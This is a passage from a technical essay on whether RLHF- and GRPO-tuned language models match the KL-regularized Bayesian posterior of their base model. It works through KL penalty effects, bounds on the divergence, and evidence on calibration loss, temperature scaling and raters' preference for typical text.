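Suppose the base model writes "benign" with probability 0.20, "harmless" with 0.10 and "malignant" with 0.70, and the first two words earn a reward of 1. Every posterior keeps the odds of "benign" to "harmless" at 2 to 1, but solving Sinha and colleagues' equations gives different odds. The table compares the posterior with that solution when "benign" and "harmless" reach a combined probability of 99 percent.

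| | "Benign" | "Harmless" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.66 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 |
| Gradient of expected reward | 0.93 | 0.06 | 14 to 1 |

If the second kind of training continues indefinitely, the probability of "harmless" goes to zero.

Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". Their proof covers the objective without a penalty, and adding one changes the outcome. In the same idealized model, if no outcome has zero probability, the gradient of the penalized objective vanishes only at π*, so the odds eventually return to 2 to 1. But they rise first, because the penalty has no gradient when the tuned model equals the base model. The odds return slowly when β is small, and a model whose training stops too soon can be less varied than either the base model or the posterior. This could explain the runs that wrote only "1". Sampling noise early in training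 could have put "2" ahead in the others.

Another of their experiments suggests a departure from the target. An agent on a grid could reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, with the same reward for both. After training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it reached A nearly 100 percent of the time. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimum would make every path equally likely, and the agent would reach A 35/42 of the time, or about 83 percent.

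Sinha and colleagues' correction divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. If the reward is a probability of approval, this is the distribution we get by conditioning a uniform base model on approval. This case is the most favorable to the desirability reading.

They tested the correction on reasoning problems with several valid solutions, using Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional structures, and from 10 to 61 percent for logical expressions. All the methods included a KL penalty. The correction increased variety, but these results only compare trained models with each other, so they don't show whether ordinary GRPO had fallen short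 of its own posterior.

### Measuring the distance

A more direct test is to measure the divergence between the tuned model and π*. We can calculate it from the objective J and log Z using the variational identity. We can estimate J from the model's own samples alone, but not log Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) describes how to bound log Z from below and above.

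In the simplest version, we draw K texts from a model q and give each one the weight

w(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / q(x)

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. If we replace one of the K texts with an exact sample from π*, the logarithm is too high on average, which gives an upper bound.

In the biopsy example, log Z is −0.968. Take a model that writes "benign" with probability 0.80:

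| Texts drawn (K) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.035 | −0.892 |
| 2 | −1.007 | −0.926 |

The bounds tighten as K grows. Once we know log Z accurately, we can use the model's own samples to measure how far it is from the posterior.

For long texts, this simple version needs too many samples, because nearly all the weight falls on a few of them. Zhao and colleagues instead build the texts token by token. After each step, they use learned functions to estimate how well each partial text will turn out, then copy the promising ones and drop the others. Errors in these functions make the bounds looser but not invalid.

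The upper bound requires an exact sample from π*, and filtering can supply one if the reward is a log probability of approval. For an arbitrary reward, exact filtering requires an upper limit on the weights, a difficulty that also arose in defining the optimality event O. The measurement is therefore easiest when O is an observable event. It also requires more samples as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, only about 3 percent of the biopsy letters would pass the filter.

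Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring the divergence in both directions. Training minimizes KL(π‖π*), which can stay small even if the model has stopped giving an answer that π* gives often. If the model writes "benign" 99.99 percent of the time, KL(π‖π*) is 0.46 and KL(π*‖π) is 2.7. As the model's probability of "malignant" approaches zero, KL(π‖π*) stays near 0.46 while KL(π*‖π) grows without limit. They suggest using KL(π*‖π) to detect missing answers in models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm.

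### Reward and the square root of KL

Developers more often track how reward rises with divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues leave unexplained why reward rises with the square root of this divergence. The posteriors follow the same pattern when rewards are normally distributed, so one might take this as a sign that training keeps models close to the posteriors.

It is weak evidence, because almost any training method produces the same pattern at first. For a small change to the model, the gain in reward is proportional to the size of the change, while the KL divergence is proportional to its square. The reward gain is then approximately

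ρ·σ·√(2·KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the base model and ρ is the correlation between each text's reward and the change in its log probability. For the posteriors, ρ = 1. A developer could compare the measured slope with σ·√2 to see how efficiently training is using its divergence.

A slope close to the maximum does not rule out a collapse. In the example with "benign" and "harmless", ρ is 0.99 at the start of training on expected reward alone, yet the odds between the words eventually reach 14 to 1. The curve depends mostly on how well training separates good texts from bad ones, and much less on how it divides probability among equally good texts.

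### Stopping early

A developer can also keep a model close to the base model without a penalty, by stopping training early. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments. A commenter on Korbak's Alignment Forum post expected that developers could drop the penalty from the reward if they tuned PPO well, because PPO already limits how fast the model changes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always use an explicit penalty, but that models usually stay near the base model because training rarely runs to convergence.

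Staying near the base model is not enough to make the result a posterior. It would be one under a particular update rule, the natural gradient, if the developer could adjust every text's probability separately. Each text's log probability then changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average, and after time t the model is

π₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)) / Z

This is the posterior with β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 10 gives exactly the optimum for β = 0.1. The ordinary gradient follows a different path, which is why the odds of "benign" to "harmless" rose from 2:1 to 14:1.

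So training without a penalty can, in principle, produce a conditional of the base model, with training time playing the role of β. But the objective doesn't guarantee this, because its optimum depends only on which texts have the highest reward. Any connection to the base model comes from where training starts and the path it takes. Anyone who reads such a model's probabilities as conditional predictions has to show that the path stayed close to the posteriors.

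### When the code penalizes something else

Even developers who include a KL penalty may not get the one they intended. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos (2025), say that GRPO may have penalized KL(π₀‖π) when its designers meant to penalize KL(π‖π₀).

The mistake is easy to make because training code estimates the divergence from samples. Let u = π₀(x)/π(x) for a text x that the model wrote. GRPO uses the estimate

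u − 1 − log u

The estimate's average over the model's samples is exactly KL(π‖π₀), because the average of u is 1. But training uses the gradient, and if the code differentiates this estimate while treating the samples as fixed, the result is on average the gradient of KL(π₀‖π) instead. The simpler estimate −log u also has the right average, but its gradient computed this way averages to zero, so there is effectively no penalty. Including β·log u in the reward, as in the r′ of Korbak and colleagues, gives the correct gradient. Two training programs can therefore report the same KL divergence but have different optima.

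GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty on KL(π₀‖π):

π(x) = β·π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In 2025, Vojnovic and Yun likewise concluded that GRPO's stationary point, where the average update is zero, does not follow the exponential formula.

The rewarded coin, where only "heads" earns a reward, shows how much this matters.

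| β | "Tails" with a penalty on KL(π‖π₀) | "Tails" with a penalty on KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0.0005 |

The second optimum resembles a posterior in some ways. Texts with equal rewards keep their base odds relative to each other, and texts with higher rewards become more likely relative to the rest. So the simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in which GRPO kept two equally rewarded groups, doesn't show which penalty the code applied.

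However, Λ depends on the whole base distribution, so the same reward difference can have different effects. At β = 0.1, the second optimum multiplies the odds of "heads" by 20 if the base model writes it half the time, and by 32 if the base model writes it 30 percent of the time. The exponential formula multiplies them by about 22,000 in both cases. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between two texts doesn't depend on their prior probabilities. We could invent an event that reproduces the result for one base model, as we could for the weighted die, but another base model would need a different event.

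GRPO in its original form also divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. With the correct KL penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, measured under the tuned model. For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt where the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 on one where it succeeds 99 percent of the time. The tuned distribution keeps its exponential form, but the effective β on the second prompt is about a fifth of that on the first. Recovering a credence from the tuned odds therefore requires the effective β for that particular prompt.

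### Conditioning on a correct answer

Self-distillation, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, has a different target. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives a correct answer along with the question. The student receives only the question and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

If the teacher is the base model and always sees the same correct answer, and there is no KL penalty, the student's optimum is the base model's distribution given that answer in the prompt. This fits the conditional-prediction reading better than most reward training does, because the condition is a piece of text and there is no reward scale to choose.

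In practice, the correct answers vary, and the student's optimum is proportional to the geometric average of the teacher's distributions. This can reduce variety among correct answers, which an equal reward for all of them cannot do. Suppose the base odds between two correct answers are 2 to 1, the teacher is shown them in the same proportion, and being shown either answer multiplies its odds against the other by 4. The average change in log odds is (2/3 − 1/3)·log 4, so the student's odds become 3.2 to 1. If a teacher with those odds trains another student in the same way, the odds rise to about 6.5 to 1.

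In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' simulation with two equally rewarded groups, self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every β. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which several routes lead to the target. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, but it explored fewer kinds of route than GRPO and solved few additional problems with further attempts. They attribute part of this loss to the optimum itself, so better optimization alone would not restore the missing routes.

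## Do measured probabilities change as the formula predicts?

To measure a tuned model's distance from the posterior, one needs the reward, β and a good estimate of Z. A simpler comparison needs only the probabilities that the base and tuned models give to the same answers, because the odds form says how they should be related:

log tuned odds = log base odds + (reward difference)/β

What this predicts depends on whether the reward difference itself varies with the base odds.

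### Shifting and multiplying

Suppose first that the reward does not depend on the probability the base model assigns to a text. Tuning then adds a constant to the log odds. For example, the raters' preference for good news adds log 4 to the log odds of "benign", whether the base model gave the word a probability of 0.30 or 0.70.

Now suppose that raters also favor text that the base model already finds probable. The reward is then

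r(x) = q(x) + α·log π₀(x)

where q(x) is the quality of the text in other respects and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x)/β)

Tuning multiplies the log odds between two texts of equal quality by 1 + α/β. If α is twice β, the log odds triple, and a base probability of 0.70 for one of the two texts becomes 0.70³/(0.70³ + 0.30³) = 0.93.

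| Base probability | After a shift of log 4 | After multiplication by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The two are hard to tell apart from a single question, since 0.70 ends up at about the same place either way, but the difference is obvious across several. A temperature of 3 divides every log odds by 3, so it turns the right-hand column back into the base probabilities. No single temperature does this for the middle column. The last row needs a temperature of 1.6 and the row above it needs 2.6, while no finite temperature brings 0.80 back to 0.50 and no positive one brings 0.63 back to 0.30. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, so it can't make an answer the most probable again after another has overtaken it.

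Subtracting a single constant is unlikely to correct the shift, because a reward for good news moves the answers to some questions toward "yes" and others toward "no". If the shift were the same on every question, Platt scaling could correct it by fitting a scale and a shift to the model's scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling with no shift.

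An exponent above 1 can have causes other than raters liking typical text. With the grader who knows the biopsy result, training only on true letters changed the odds of "benign" from 3:7 to 9:49, which doubles the log odds and so gives an exponent of 2.

The multiplication also applies to whole texts, whereas the temperature setting acts on one token at a time. Suppose that "malignant" is always followed by one of two equally probable endings and "benign" by a single ending, so that the three complete letters have base probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Cubing and rescaling these gives "malignant" a total of 0.76, whereas cubing and rescaling the probabilities of the two words alone would give it 0.93. Applying a temperature of 3 to that word then gives 0.60 instead of the original 0.70. Single-token answers avoid this problem. High temperatures also damage longer outputs. In *Probabilistic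 Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, at most 30 percent of any model's outputs were valid at a temperature of 3.

### Early results on calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. This format avoids the problem of synonyms because each option corresponds to one token. The largest models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests.

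In what they call a quick experiment, the researchers also looked at a model tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration appeared very poor, but a single temperature adjustment, dividing its scores by 2.5, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They noted a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where the tuned models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

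OpenAI reported the same loss of calibration when it released GPT-4 in 2023. It compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percent. This measure groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The comparison shows that post-training changed the probabilities, but not whether it shifted or multiplied the log odds. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the pattern as general: language models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

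### What a temperature repair shows

Kadavath and colleagues' temperature repair is what we would expect if tuning had raised every probability to the power 2.5. But calibration is an average over many questions, and adjusting the temperature can correct that average without restoring the individual probabilities. The repair therefore doesn't show that the base model's credences survived tuning in a sharpened form.

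Tuning that only shifts log odds can produce what looks like overconfidence. For example, a calibrated base model's log odds on a set of yes-or-no questions might be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Tuning might then add a random shift to each question's log odds, with the same standard deviation and no relation to the truth. Where the tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98, "yes" is right only about 82 percent of the time. A temperature of 2.7 lowers the 0.98 to 0.82 and works about equally well at other levels of confidence.

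The correction does not recover the base model's credences. For about two thirds of the questions at 0.98, the base model had given "yes" a probability between 0.64 and 0.97, and the corrected model gives all of them 0.82. The tuned model's preferred answer also differs from the base model's on a quarter of all questions, whereas multiplication would never change it. Checking whether credences were preserved therefore requires comparing the two models answer by answer.

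Even a perfect match after correction wouldn't make the tuned numbers credences. A doctor might be 70 percent sure that a growth is malignant, but follow a rule of picking the likelier diagnosis more often than her confidence warrants, and so write "malignant" 93 percent of the time in such cases. Someone who knows her rule can calculate the 0.70 from the 0.93, but the 0.93 is still a frequency of choice. A successful temperature correction is therefore compatible with the policy reading. It would support the narrower claim that the tuned output preserves the base model's credences in a recoverable form.

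Multiplication complicates the desirability reading. If two texts are equally good and raters prefer the more typical one, the ratio of tuned to base probability reflects only that preference. The ratio would still accurately indicate which text raters approve of, but not which one is better.

### How much do raters favor typical text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters' preference for familiar text is a major cause of the loss of variety in tuned models. Their remedy, which gives the paper its title, is to ask a model for several answers with a probability for each. Their explanation of the loss uses the same reward as above, so it leads to the exponent 1 + α/β.

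To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in typicality, measured as average log probability per token. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

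A rougher check used four preference datasets, one of which has GPT-4's judgments instead of human ones. Five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This is better than chance, but often only slightly.

These results are good evidence that α is positive, but much weaker evidence about the size of the exponent. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn 0.70 into 0.997. But the regression used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then 1.06, and 0.70 becomes 0.71. The two calculations agree for single-token answers, but the HelpSteer raters judged full responses and may not favor a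 typical letter on a multiple-choice test to the same degree.

The estimate of α may also reflect more than raters' preference for familiar text. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and if the base model gives clearer writing a higher probability, α will include some of the raters' preference for clarity. The formula gives the same optimum either way, so this affects whether we should call the sharpening a bias, but not the predicted probabilities.

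*Verbalized Sampling* derives the exponent from the formula for the optimum rather than measuring it in a tuned model. If the derivation is right, tuning on raters' preferences should make the probabilities of equally good answers more unequal, while tuning on an automatic check should not. Comparing models tuned in these two ways would be a useful test of the explanation.

### Does one temperature suffice?

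A single temperature calibrates post-trained models surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, tested post-trained versions of three open models on MMLU. They fitted a single temperature using the correct answers as a benchmark for their own method.

| Model | Calibration error before | After one fitted temperature |
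|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 5.2% |

Some remaining errors don't show up in the average. After the correction, Gemma's worst group still had an 18 percent gap between confidence and accuracy.

They also chose a temperature without using the correct answers, by matching the tuned model's probabilities as closely as possible to those of its pretrained version. If post-training had only multiplied the log odds, and the pretrained model was well calibrated, this should have given the same temperature as choosing it with the correct answers. For Llama, it left the calibration error at 10.3 percent, almost no improvement. The two temperatures therefore differ, and we can reject pure multiplication for this model.

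The trouble comes partly from questions on which the pretrained and tuned models prefer different answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already analyzed this case. The pretrained model's confidence on such questions understates how often the tuned model is right, so matching it makes the temperature too high and leaves the tuned model underconfident. The paper therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. In the 2026 tests, this reduced the error to 7.8 percent for Llama and 5.1 percent for Qwen, but only to 16.8 percent for Gemma. It also removes the cases that count most clearly against pure multiplication.

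If the tuned model is right more often than the pretrained model's confidence implies, some of the change was toward the truth. The shifts in the imaginary example were random, but in this case undoing the whole change would discard information that post-training added.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compares base and chat models on prompts that call for a number from some distribution. The most probable token received 28 percent of the probability on average in base models and 66 percent in chat models, against an ideal of 23 percent. This increase is consistent with sharpening, but the most probable token was the same in only 48 percent of cases, whereas under pure multiplication it would always be the same. The paper takes the 48 percent as a sign that the most probable token often stays the same, which is fair, since there are many numbers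 to choose from. The base models had no strong preference, so a small shift could have put another number first, and multiplication would then have amplified its lead. A combination of shift and multiplication fits these figures better than either alone.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that repeatedly asking a tuned model for one answer is a "structurally degenerate" way to obtain a distribution. Either a large shift or a large exponent could cause this degeneracy.

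Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, drop the assumption of a single temperature and predict one for each token, because RLHF changes calibration by different amounts in different places. They report improvements of 10 to 50 percent over earlier calibration methods on three benchmarks. If tuning had applied the same exponent everywhere, separate temperatures should have helped little. The formula doesn't require one exponent, since α may be larger for some kinds of text than for others.

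The amount of training may also matter. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that developers can at first restore calibration without losing performance, but that models enter a regime where this is no longer possible as fine-tuning continues in pursuit of better performance. This fits the warning by Kadavath and colleagues about more intensive training, though the finding concerns calibration in general, not just temperature.

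These results are consistent with the formula for π*, which allows any mixture of shifting and multiplying, depending on the reward. They count against the simpler idea that a tuned model is its base model at a lower temperature. That conclusion applies only to post-training as a whole, because the released models had also been trained on example answers. Comparing them with their pretrained versions therefore mixes the effects of the examples with those of the reward.

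### A direct test

To test the formula itself, one would take many pairs of answers to the same prompts and fit the equation

log[π(a)/π(b)] = s·log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + k·[r(a) − r(b)]

At the exact optimum, s = 1 and k = 1/β, and every pair fits exactly. One pair can't determine both coefficients, so the test needs prompts where the base odds and the rewards vary separately.

The predicted s depends on the reward. If r is the reward used in training, it already includes any preference for typical text, so s should still be 1. If a researcher instead uses quality ratings that leave out this preference, s should be 1 + α/β. Running both versions would show how much of the sharpening is due to the reward. An s above 1 with the actual training reward would mean that training had sharpened the model more than its objective implies. Sinha and colleagues' equations produce this extra sharpening when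 there is no KL penalty. They changed the odds of "benign" to "harmless" from 2:1 to 14:1, which corresponds to an s of about 3.8.

None of the results above comes from this regression. The regression in *Verbalized Sampling* predicts raters' choices, not a tuned model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues compare tuned with pretrained probabilities, but they fit only a temperature and include no reward.

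The test requires the reference model from the KL penalty and the reward scores from training. Answers of similar length are preferable, because length could otherwise dominate the fit. Ratings are a risky substitute for the training reward because they are noisy. When the reward and the base probability rise together, this noise makes k too small and s too large, because s picks up part of the reward's effect. The regression would then show more sharpening than the objective produces, even if the model had reached π* exactly.

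The reward also has to come from a source other than the two models. DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π/π₀), is calculated from the same probabilities that the regression is supposed to explain. Using it would give a perfect fit, with s = 1 and k = 1/β, however badly the training had gone.
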